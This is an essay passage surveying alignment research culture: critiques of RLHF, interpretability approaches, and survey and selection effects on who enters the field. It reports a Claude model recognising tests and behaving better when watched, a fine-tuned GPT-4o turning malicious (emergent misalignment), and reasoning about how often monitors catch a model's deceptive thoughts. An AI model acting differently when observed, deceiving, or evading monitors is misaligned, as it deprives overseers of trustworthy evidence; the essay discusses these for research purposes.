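Ngo finds this suspect. OpenAI reported in 2022 that the people who rated its models preferred InstructGPT, a model trained with RLHF, to a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. Ngo assumes OpenAI had already trained that version on human-written examples. If so, the result would count directly against Christiano. But OpenAI's statement mentions only GPT-3. If OpenAI meant the ordinary model, the comparison shows only the combined benefit of the examples and RLHF. The evaluator Beth Barnes also pointed out that InstructGPT had probably learned the tastes of those particular raters, and Ngo accepted that this could shrink the effect considerably. He still thinks Christiano should have discussed the result.

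Several readers asked Ngo what alternative he was comparing events with. One replied to the first post of *What just happened?* that capabilities may simply have been much easier to advance than alignment. In that case, a poor ratio of alignment progress to capabilities progress does not show that anyone made a mistake, unless a better route was available. Another said that Google, Facebook and Nvidia would have kept working on AI, with fewer people in charge who worried about extinction. A third estimated that the safety community had brought AI development forward by two to four years at most.

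In the earlier model of direct work and foundations, losing a few days changes almost nothing, but losing two years out of seven leaves foundations with no chance. Direct work loses much less, and it loses nothing if better systems to study make it 40% more productive. People who have faith in theory therefore have more reason to be angry about RLHF than people who don't, even if the two groups agree on every fact.

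Ngo doesn't think anyone, himself included, can estimate these quantities reliably. He wants the community to presume that people who appeal to them are rationalising, unless they have shown unusual integrity, for instance by publicly criticising their employer. One reader replied that such a strict rule would exclude a lot of good work, and another that people can rationalise their choice of virtues as easily as their forecasts. Ngo's history also includes such judgements. He accused Amodei of being unwilling to hold back a paper on how language models improve with size, but withdrew the charge after readers produced evidence against it, including that OpenAI had delayed the paper for about six months.

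Ngo also gave some ground on RLHF after a reader pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of prosaic methods, had praised the OpenAI study of summaries. Yudkowsky praised it because the researchers had predicted that their method would fail if pushed too far, and had measured when it did. Ngo said this moved him a little towards thinking that the work had been a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight.

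### Marks on scientific foundations

Sam Marks leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which works on supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check. He told Ngo that he would have made most of the same choices as Christiano, and would change course if he became convinced that those choices had made things worse. But he thinks Ngo is wrong about what good science looks like.

Marks argues that scientists can't avoid every question whose answer might improve capabilities, because alignment and capabilities research overlap, and that working in secret slows science down in other ways. Marks also argues that researchers shouldn't skip simple methods. If debate had seemed to work before anybody had tried RLHF, researchers couldn't have told whether the debating helped or whether the human ratings alone explained the result. Marks considers practical applications a good way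 to find out which insights are real, notes that many interpretability researchers regard their own field as full of illusory progress, and suspects that Ngo is too sure he can recognise real progress by argument alone.

Ngo denied wanting to put any question off limits. He complained that the answer to "does this work?" provides very little information. Someone who was simply fascinated by debate between AI systems could learn many things about it that a person looking for a better training method would overlook, as Darwin learned from beetles that other people found ordinary.

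In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, an earlier post from 2026, Ngo describes how he thinks the demand for results that outsiders could recognise harmed alignment research. Machine learning researchers used to think of an AI system's goal as a reward function that somebody writes down, so even giving a system an instruction in ordinary English did not fit their concepts. Alignment researchers spent years translating their ideas into that language, and Ngo thinks some of the ideas got worse as a result. The term "goal misgeneralization", for example, suggests that a system has generalised incorrectly from its training, when the deeper problem is that nobody has defined correct generalisation. He now has a low opinion of the main paper in which he attempted this kind of translation. The pressure he describes came from wanting to persuade mainstream researchers. A deadline strengthens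 that pressure, but researchers can feel it without one.

Marks's test protects researchers against fooling themselves, but it also excludes work that has no application yet. How much that matters depends on the research question. Researchers can fairly test a method for catching errors in computer code on today's models, but they can't do the same for a definition of justified trust between an agent and its successor. By Marks's standard, such a definition could look like an illusion for a long time, whether or not it was one.

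Marks said that things could be going much worse so far. He said that today's models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, that they write out something like their reasoning in plain language, and that they are useful for tasks that nobody can score automatically. He credited some of this to the decision to build AI out of language models, which some safety researchers had favoured as safer. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected but put most of it down to luck.

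### Urgency, money and silence

Urgency is only one of the causes in Ngo's history. He reports that Jan Leike, a safety researcher then at DeepMind, argued in 2019 that advanced AI was about six years away, and that Leike and Amodei expected it to exist by now. Anyone who believed that had a good reason to work on existing systems. Leike and Amodei judged the speed of progress better than almost all their colleagues, but they set the date too early. A six-year theoretical project that began in 2019 would have had time to finish. Ngo advises researchers today to panic less about forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon.

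But urgency doesn't explain why so much of the work turned into products. MIRI's staff were at least as frightened, and they kept their results secret partly to avoid speeding anything up. Jan Kulveit, who works on theories of interacting agents in Prague, recalls that in early 2023 his group saw how to make language models more capable by giving them space to think and tools for acting. They published none of it and went back to theory. Both groups also feared extinction, but they had no product to sell, and their work went in other directions. Kulveit adds that nobody gets credit for steps they didn't take, and his group had trouble keeping people and raising money.

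Kulveit doubts that many people decide to endanger the world for a salary. He thinks their beliefs shift until the rewarding choice looks harmless or even helpful, and that intelligence only helps them find better excuses. Ngo says that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. Believing that the world is in danger can make this worse, because people can use that belief to excuse almost anything. But a researcher who expected to have fifty years could still be tempted in the same way.

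Lack of accountability is harder to separate from fear. Ngo believes that Christiano opposed Amodei's push for larger models inside OpenAI, but he has found no public criticism of the company from Christiano's years there. That could be ordinary loyalty to an employer. Ngo also found that he had once downvoted a forum post about the community's reluctance to challenge AI companies, because he was afraid that alignment researchers would alienate OpenAI. Staying on good terms with a company seems prudent if you think its actions may determine whether everyone lives, and it also suits your career.

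### A puzzle about clock arithmetic

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. Its most ambitious aim is to reverse-engineer a neural network completely, as a programmer might recover source code from a finished program. One of the best examples began as a puzzle with no obvious use, and Ngo mentions research on that puzzle as the kind of curiosity-driven work he would like to see more of.

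In 2022 Alethea Power and her colleagues at OpenAI reported on small networks that learned arithmetic on a clock face. They trained one network to do division on a clock with 97 hours, using half of the possible problems. After fewer than a thousand training steps it answered nearly all of these correctly but did badly on the other half, so it had evidently memorised the answers. Most people would have stopped training at that point, but Power's team continued, and after close to a million steps the network could solve the unseen problems too. They called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

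Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 what such a network had learned. Theirs added numbers on a clock with 113 hours, and they trained it on 30% of the possible pairs. They found that it turns each number into an angle and adds the angles with identities from school trigonometry, such as

$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb.$$

It then gives each possible answer $c$ a score of roughly

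$$\sum_k\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big),\qquad w_k=\frac{2\pi k}{113},$$

using about five values of $k$. At the right answer every cosine equals 1. At a wrong answer the cosines differ and partly cancel, so the right one wins.

Once the researchers knew the method, they could watch it develop. The network memorised its examples in the first 1,400 passes through the data, then gradually built the trigonometric method until about pass 9,400. During that second period its score on unseen problems hardly improved, because the memorised answers still interfered. The sudden jump came only when training, which favours small weights, removed those answers.

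The lesson for safety is that an ability can form inside a network well before any behavioural test reveals it. Later researchers found that some ordinary language models also represent numbers as angles when they add. Others trained slightly different networks on the clock problem and found a different algorithm, so the explanation does not cover even every small network. Skilled people also took a long time to explain a model with a single layer, while commercial models have dozens of layers and a far harder task than addition.

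### The pragmatic turn

Nanda now runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and he has given up hope of doing the same for large models. In July 2025, as Wiblin summarises an interview with him, Nanda hoped instead that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would help people to muddle through, alongside other safeguards. That December his team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on the critical path to AGI going well. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do whatever people can.)

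*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses an example from Anthropic in which a Claude model sometimes recognised that it was being tested. This made its good behaviour less convincing, so the researchers wanted to know how it would act if it did not suspect a test. A simple technique, called steering, is to record the model's internal activity on texts that look like tests and on texts that don't, then subtract the difference between the two averages while the model runs. This weakens the model's suspicion that it is being tested. Steering worked better than more complex methods, and it doesn't require an explanation of how the model comes to suspect a test.

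Nanda's team recommends trying such simple methods first and inventing new ones only when they fail. It judges progress on proxy tasks, measurable problems that stand in for the ones that will matter later. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* accepts that curiosity can be very effective but warns of "rabbit holes". It advises researchers to start somewhere likely to be useful, limit the time they spend exploring, and then check their findings on a proxy task.

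These rules are sensible for people who expect a deadline, and the time limit prevents the worst outcome, in which a researcher spends five years on a beautiful structure that means nothing. But they would probably have prevented the discovery of grokking, since no sensible time limit allows for a thousand times as much training after a network has apparently finished learning. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* raises a related objection. Looking inside a model takes extra effort, and under the new rules it has to compete with methods that don't look inside. The work that scores best will survive, even if other work might explain more.

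Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the ambitious version the same month. He argues that knowing a mechanism lets you choose between explanations that predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is scheming. He also expects real understanding to carry over better to future systems, and he maintains that ambitious research does have a way to measure progress. His team trained small language models in which nearly all the connections were set to zero. The circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark, were about sixteen times smaller than in ordinary models that performed equally well. But models like these need a hundred to a thousand times as much computing power.

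Nanda's figure of 90% illustrates the disagreement between the two sides. Suppose a model has to think about deceiving people three times before it does so. If each thought has an independent 81% chance of being caught, all three go undetected less than 1% of the time. But if detectors can never detect one concept in ten, there is a 10% chance that deception is among them, and monitoring the model for longer doesn't help. Other safeguards might catch what interpretability misses, which is why Nanda wants to combine them. Gao is trying to leave nothing undetectable, which is worth more than a better detector only if he or his successors succeed in time.

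Gao treats understanding as the goal and does not expect a curious researcher to show an immediate use for each discovery. Nanda's team treats curiosity as a way to find useful methods and sets aside a limited amount of time for it. Both have a practical purpose and worry about dangerous AI, but they differ mainly in how long they are prepared to wait for an answer.

### Engineering and science

Ngo objected to the new approach in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans that would pay off within ten years. In the discussion that followed, he distinguished science-type work on alignment from engineering-type work. Science-type work could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and if it succeeds, people will know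 before they rely on it. Engineering-type work tries to make models behave better by any available means. Ngo accepts that it may reduce the risk, but he thinks that would take luck, and that it can also do harm.

A defender of the pragmatic approach replied that the "vast, vast majority" of progress comes from engineering-type work, a term they used broadly to include much academic research that most people would call science. On this view, monitoring a model's written reasoning or limiting what an untrusted model can do might well be what prevents a catastrophe, even if nobody could be certain of that in advance. Asking for work that "reliably" improves things sets a standard that almost no work meets, including theory.

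The claim about progress is probably right, and the hepatitis B vaccine, which worked before anyone fully understood the disease, supports it. But most engineering improves through failures that people notice and survive, as when builders learn from a bridge collapse. If a future AI system could hide its failures, or if people couldn't recover from the first serious one, the record of engineering would be a poor guide. The two sides really disagree about how often that will happen, and they can't settle it from the history of technology.

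The two sides also disagree about who is working on the problem. *PSA*, a 2026 post, claims that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI, and lists little more than two small organisations, parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered individuals. A reply to *PSA* agreed that people underrate foundational work, but asked why the list included one speculative kind of interpretability and left out everyone who builds on current interpretability work or learns about oversight by making real products more honest.

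Some of the best recent work is hard to place on either side. In early 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues were studying whether models can describe habits they picked up in training when they noticed that models trained to write insecure code rated themselves low on sharing human values. They followed this up by asking unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, of a GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the user wasn't told about. It gave malicious answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set. The original model almost never did, and neither did a model trained on the same code when the user had asked for insecure examples for a class, so the apparent intention mattered more than the code.

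This discovery, called emergent misalignment, had practical results within months. OpenAI researchers found a pattern of internal activity, which they associated with a "toxic persona", that grew stronger in the affected models and could be used to warn of the problem. They also found that a few hundred good examples were enough to undo the misalignment. Until then, the idea that a model adopts a character had come largely from people outside the main safety organisations, and in a 2026 reply to Ngo, Gao still called such theories "unfalsifiable just so stories". But researchers can at least measure, strengthen and weaken the toxic persona. Evans's group works on AI safety because it thinks the dangers are serious, and it found emergent misalignment by following up an odd result that was not the goal of any proxy task.

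## Who enters alignment research, who stays and who is funded

Alignment research could have many frightened people and few patient theorists even if fear had no effect on how anyone thinks. The mix of researchers can change because of who enters the field, who leaves, and which of those who want to stay get funding.

### Alarm and the decision to enter

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people could do alignment research. A hundred of them are alarmed about AI, and each has a 20% chance of entering the field. The other 900 each have a 1% chance. On average, 20 alarmed people and 9 others enter. About 69% of the field is then alarmed, compared with 10% of the people it drew from, although nobody has changed their mind. Someone who met only the 29 researchers might think the work had made them alarmed.

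The extra entrants could make up for a large drop in what each alarmed person produces, but only if everyone can be funded. If funders can pay only ten people and pick them at random from the 29, about seven will be alarmed, and no extra researchers will offset any harm that alarm does to their thinking.

So far the field has had room for more people each year. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis*, which compiles other people's estimates, gives a total of 1,100 full-time equivalents in AI safety in 2025. About 600 of them do technical work, and that number has grown by 21% a year since 2020. Such totals depend heavily on definitions. For example, Arb Research, using a loose count, found more than 500 people in one branch of prosaic alignment.

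### What researchers said in 2024

In spring 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 people in the field. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that most respondents were under 30 and 84% were men. On a standard personality questionnaire, they scored higher than the general population on neuroticism (a tendency to feel negative emotions), openness, conscientiousness and extraversion.

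Berg and colleagues suggest that neuroticism, or sensitivity to negative emotion, may be part of what draws people to AI safety. This is more plausible than the idea that the job made them anxious, because adults' neuroticism scores are fairly stable. But the comparison group came from the paper that validated the questionnaire, and neuroticism tends to fall with age, so the researchers may have scored higher partly because they were young.

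Respondents were most enthusiastic about interpretability and evaluations (tests of what AI systems can and will do) and least enthusiastic about theory. They also doubted that current research was on track to solve alignment. Berg and colleagues suspect that people prefer the popular areas because progress there is quicker, easier to measure and more prestigious. They openly want more money for neglected approaches, including their own. Their explanation may still be right, but people hired to do interpretability would probably rate it highly even without these advantages.

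Most respondents did not expect AGI within five years, yet they thought most of their colleagues did. Opinions have probably changed since then, because AI has advanced. But a newcomer who drops a slow project because everybody seems to expect AGI soon may still be responding to a belief that most people in the field don't hold.

One result bears directly on urgency and theory. The survey included choices between a small sum of money now and a larger one later. Psychologists use these to estimate a person's discount rate $k$, on the assumption that $A$ dollars after a delay of $D$ days feel worth

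$$\frac{A}{1+kD}$$

today. With $k=0.01$, a promise of $55 in 100 days feels worth $27.50. With $k=0.001$, it feels worth $50. Most alignment researchers had very low rates, and those with higher rates were slightly more favourable to theory ($r=0.19$, $p=0.03$). Berg and colleagues suggest that people who care less about the future feel less urgency, and so have more time for impractical work.

This is weak evidence. The correlation accounts for less than 4% of the variation in support for theory, and it is one of many possible correlations in the survey. Testing 20 unrelated pairs of answers gives a 46% chance that at least one will reach $p=0.03$ by luck. The explanation is also a bit too flexible, because one could have explained the opposite correlation by saying that impatient people dislike slow research.

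### Who answered

AE Studio recruited almost all of its survey respondents through a post on the forum LessWrong, so there is no response rate. One reader suspected that the survey had mostly attracted people who put a low value on their time. Berg replied that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year, which was the population he wanted to survey.

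The length of people's experience gives a rough check on how many leave. If a field grows by 21% a year and nobody leaves, 68% of its members will have been in it for at least two years. In the AE Studio sample, the figure was roughly 40%. Newcomers may have been keener to answer, the field may have grown faster than estimated, or people may have been leaving. At 21% growth, losing about 23% of researchers each year would be enough to explain the gap. These possibilities have very different implications for whether alignment wears people out, but the survey can't distinguish between them because it reached only people who were still in the field.

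*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed the wider population from which alignment research recruits. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 answered. About two thirds were academics. Only ten were safety researchers, and most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. The published averages for the safety researchers are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered the main questions.

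Their answers still differed sharply. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57 for the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Field found that beliefs clustered around two views of AI, as a tool that people can control and switch off or as an agent that may come to resist them.

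People who held the first view tended to know less about safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to want some of the same things, such as to keep existing. Field thinks a good deal of scepticism may come from this unfamiliarity. But scepticism could easily be the cause of the unfamiliarity instead, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the danger.

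He also ran a small experiment on this, randomly giving each respondent one of four short texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news story about AI. None of the warnings changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. That fits the idea that people already have their outlook when they enter the field, but reading an essay for five minutes is a poor test of what a year among alignment researchers would do, and only 87 people got that far in the survey.

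When only 10% of people respond to a survey, who chooses to answer can skew the results a lot. Here, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But if, for example, only half of the people emailed held this view, and they answered at a rate of 15% while everyone else answered at 5%, the overall response rate would still be 10% and 75% of respondents would agree. "Concerned" is also a mild word. Since 43% said that people overstate the risks, probably about a fifth of respondents or more agreed with both statements.

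### Two camps from one population

Entry can also create a conflict between unrelated motives. Suppose that out of 1,000 people, 10% are alarmed about AI and 10% are curious about the theory of minds and machines. If the two motives are independent, ten people have both. Suppose also that anyone with either motive enters the field.

| | Curious | Not curious | Share who are curious |
|---|---|---|---|
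| **Alarmed entrants** | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| **Entrants who are not alarmed** | 90 | 0 | 100% |
| **Everyone in the population** | 100 | 900 | 10% |

Of the 190 entrants, all those who are not alarmed are curious, because otherwise they would not have entered, but only 10% of the alarmed are curious. Alarm and curiosity are therefore correlated at about $-0.9$ in the field, though they are uncorrelated in the population. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, after a physician who noticed in the 1940s that unrelated diseases can appear related among hospital patients.

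Some people also enter alignment research for a job or because a friend did. If 10% of people who are neither alarmed nor curious enter, 53% of the entrants who are not alarmed are curious, still far more than the 10% among the alarmed. So if a comparison of worried and curious alignment researchers finds that the worried ones show little interest in ideas for their own sake, that doesn't show that worry made them lose it. The researchers who described losing their curiosity once they began to worry are better evidence of such a loss, because they were comparing themselves with their own past.

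The same effect could make theorists and engineers look more different than they are. If some people enter the field because abstract arguments persuade them and others because they are skilled with neural networks, the two traits will seem opposed within the field even if they are unrelated outside it.

### Routes into the field

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes a typical path. A computer science student joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows online forums about the future of AI, and takes a job building language models while keeping up with safety papers on the same forums. Ahmed and colleagues study four parts of this culture: forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research, and prize competitions. They argue that these reinforce one another, and that the community's moral convictions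 have fused with its claims to knowledge.

Their study examines institutions and practices, so we can't use it to estimate what share of researchers took this path. But it gives a reason to think selection and influence are hard to separate. The forums where a student becomes worried about extinction are also where she learns which research is considered promising, and where readers will later judge her own. Her motive and her sense of the field's standards therefore develop together.

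Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that by building their own community outside universities, researchers escaped academia's drawbacks and perhaps lost some of its strengths. One possible loss is criticism from people with no stake in the field's assumptions. But academic machine learning researchers spent years dismissing AI safety, so a theorist studying trust between AI systems might not have found a university job.

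Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, wrote in the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment*, a 2024 essay by the theorist John Wentworth, that only about 20% of recent MATS scholars had been undergraduates and roughly half were working professionals. He said the largest source of applicants in the latest round was personal recommendation, followed by posts on the social network X, an introductory course, LessWrong and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Student groups came sixth. Several of these sources belong to the network that Ahmed and her co-authors describe, though an applicant who names a friend's recommendation may have met that friend in a student group.

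Less is known about where people go afterwards. According to EA Crux Project, 37% of the people who took a course from the training organisation BlueDot in 2022 later worked full-time in AI safety. But people who sign up for such a course already want to work in the field. If 30% would have done so without the course, it was responsible for only 7 percentage points, and the cost per career change it caused was about five times the cost per participant who entered the field.

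### Wentworth on who stays

Wentworth (2024) complains that alignment researchers are like the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see. Of the several explanations he offers, the main one is selection among people who have already entered the field.

Consider two hypothetical newcomers with short grants, Alice and Bob. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors that people rely on. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, sees that she is making no progress and moves to policy work. Bob works on debate between AI systems. He soon gets small but tangible results, so he continues and his funders keep paying him. If this happens across the field, most of the people who remain will be working on problems where progress is easy.

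An example with invented numbers illustrates how fast this could happen. Suppose 100 people start on hard problems and 100 on easier ones. Each person in the first group has a 5% chance each year of a result that a funder can recognise, and each person in the second has a 60% chance. If anyone without a result from that year leaves at a yearly review, about 22 of the second group remain after three reviews, and almost certainly nobody from the first. If there is instead a single review after three years, about 14 of the first group and 94 of the second remain. Longer grants help the people working on hard problems a great deal but still leave them heavily outnumbered.

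Wentworth admits that this process would favour easy problems even if they were the right ones to work on. We therefore can't infer from the composition of the field whether Bob is wasting his time. Wentworth thinks Bob is, for reasons he gives in other essays, and asks readers to take this as given.

His second explanation is psychological. When Carol begins to see the hard part of a problem and finds no place to start, she turns back within seconds to something easier. Afterwards she finds a justification, such as that solving a simpler version will be a useful step. One reader asked whether anybody really does this. Another said that people do, and that five years earlier they had been more honest about it, saying openly that the real problems were too difficult and that they needed to eat and have friends.

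He also blames recruitment through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He thinks these clubs bring in fairly ordinary science students, while the hard problems need roughly the technical knowledge of someone with a physics doctorate and some research experience. He would like physicists to enter the field and form a community mostly separate from the present one.

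### Objections to Wentworth

Kidd's figures count against this last explanation, at least for MATS. Another critic added that dozens of people with doctorates in physics or machine learning already work on alignment. If, as Wentworth believes, nearly everyone in the field works on easy problems instead of the ones that matter, then many of these people must do so too, and a lack of technical ability can't be the whole explanation. The critic blamed incentives and wanted funders to pay people more when their results are hard for outsiders to recognise.

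The same critic thought that staying too long with a hard problem had probably done as much damage as leaving too early. Theorists disagree about which problems are the hard ones, so most of them must be wrong, and someone who won't move on may spend years on an irrelevant problem. He estimated that decision theory once took up roughly 30% of researchers' time, which he considered far too much. He also defended Carol, because solving a simplified version first is a normal way to make progress on a difficult problem. His defence is fair as long as she eventually returns to the original problem.

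Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied that most work in any field is poor and that a few people do good work anyway. He pointed out that many academics were unimpressed by GPT-2, an early language model, when it appeared. Wentworth answered that his complaint was about which ideas spread, not the amount of bad work. He agreed, though, that interpretability could plausibly handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as it seemed to have.

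A later reviewer found much of the essay insightful but objected to its picture of a good researcher as someone who confronts the problem without flinching. The reviewer wrote that people with well-developed taste can do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without directly trying to solve anything. Alice gives up because she came to help and can see that she isn't helping, whereas someone who simply found the problem fascinating might have stayed.

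If that is common, alarm could both bring people into foundational research and take them out of it. Suppose the 29 entrants in the first illustration all work on theory. Each year 30% of the alarmed ones leave for work that looks more useful, and 5% of the others leave. After five years, about three alarmed theorists and seven others remain. A survey of experienced theorists would then show that most were not alarmed. A reader might conclude that theory doesn't need alarmed people, although 20 of the original 29 came because of alarm.

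MIRI's leaders stopped supporting their theory team when they lost hope that it would produce results in time, while one early contributor to agent foundations kept working on it because he loved the mathematics. These are anecdotes, and nobody has published a record of how long theorists with different motives stay.

### Grants and what they reward

Richard Ngo argues that early funding decided what kind of field alignment became. By his figures, the foundation Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016. In 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million, about 9% of that year's total, compared with almost $10 million for groups connected with universities and $30 million for OpenAI. Ngo thinks the foundation was following prestige, and quotes a staff member who wrote that agent foundations had not won much support among AI researchers.

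The share depends largely on the OpenAI grant, which also gave the foundation's head a seat on OpenAI's board. Excluding that grant, MIRI received about 27% of the total. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) also gives its own reasons for the small first grant. Open Philanthropy's staff were unconvinced that MIRI's approach was worth more than others, and they had difficulty judging the technical quality of the research. Deferring to well-known experts is a natural response to that difficulty, so the two accounts are compatible.

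Support for MIRI later grew. Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists a further $2.65 million over two years, and Open Philanthropy gave $7.7 million in 2020. The four grants add up to about $14.6 million. They were for general support, so some of the money presumably went to MIRI's secret, software-heavy research. We therefore can't tell from the totals how much a funder was willing to spend on agent foundations in particular.

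All of this could have happened without urgency. Even a funder that expected to have fifty years could prefer famous universities to a small non-profit whose work it can't assess. Urgency may strengthen this preference, because a funder that expects little time is less able to wait and see which theorists were right.

Jan Kulveit's group in Prague chose to work on theory rather than on its ideas for more capable language models, and its research brought in little money. Kulveit thinks the group might have become larger, and its members richer and better known, if it had pursued those ideas. From 2023 to 2025, the group had trouble getting funding and keeping people. A reader who looked at past grants estimated its total funding at around $2 million. Kulveit says funding has increased since the start of 2026 and the group is now growing reasonably fast.

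His account is the only evidence for the connection, and he gives no figures for how many people left or where they went. Small research groups struggle for many reasons. The recovery also suggests that funders can come to value this work, though theorists who left in 2024 may not return.

Grant length seems to affect newcomers much as Wentworth's argument implies. One junior researcher wrote that almost everyone at that stage has a reason to keep producing papers for longer than they should. This researcher had stopped about six months earlier, and would have stopped sooner without short grants that demanded visible progress. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen warned that MATS would steer a newcomer towards fashionable topics and the next grant application. Someone defending the programme's mentoring in reply accepted part of his complaint, and hoped to give some scholars one or two years of funding without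 a six-month deadline.

### The people nobody asks

The exchange with Tsvi began when a physics student who studies field theory and thinks AI will kill everyone asked where to start. The student's only lead was MATS, which sounded to them like a good way to end up working on what is easy to study rather than what matters. If the student gives up and stays in physics, surveys of alignment researchers will miss them. Those surveys will also miss the former researcher who complained that funders had announced a desperate need for talent and then, two years later, turned down the kind of work the researcher wanted to do.

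Few surveys usefully measure why researchers work on alignment. Berg and colleagues measured personality, moral values and attitudes to risk. More than 60% of their respondents supported a pause in AI development, but someone can support a pause without being in the field because of concern about extinction. A better survey question would be whether respondents would still study alignment if they were sure that AI posed no danger.

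Training programmes are well placed to ask people whether alarm or curiosity drew them to alignment research, because they meet them before the field has had much time to change them. MATS could ask every applicant and then follow all of them for several years, including those it rejects. Applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff should be fairly similar, so differences in what they do later would mostly come from the programme. Comparing the alarmed with the curious within each group would show whether alarmed people give up on theory sooner. With around a hundred places in a round, detecting anything but a large effect would take several years of applicants.
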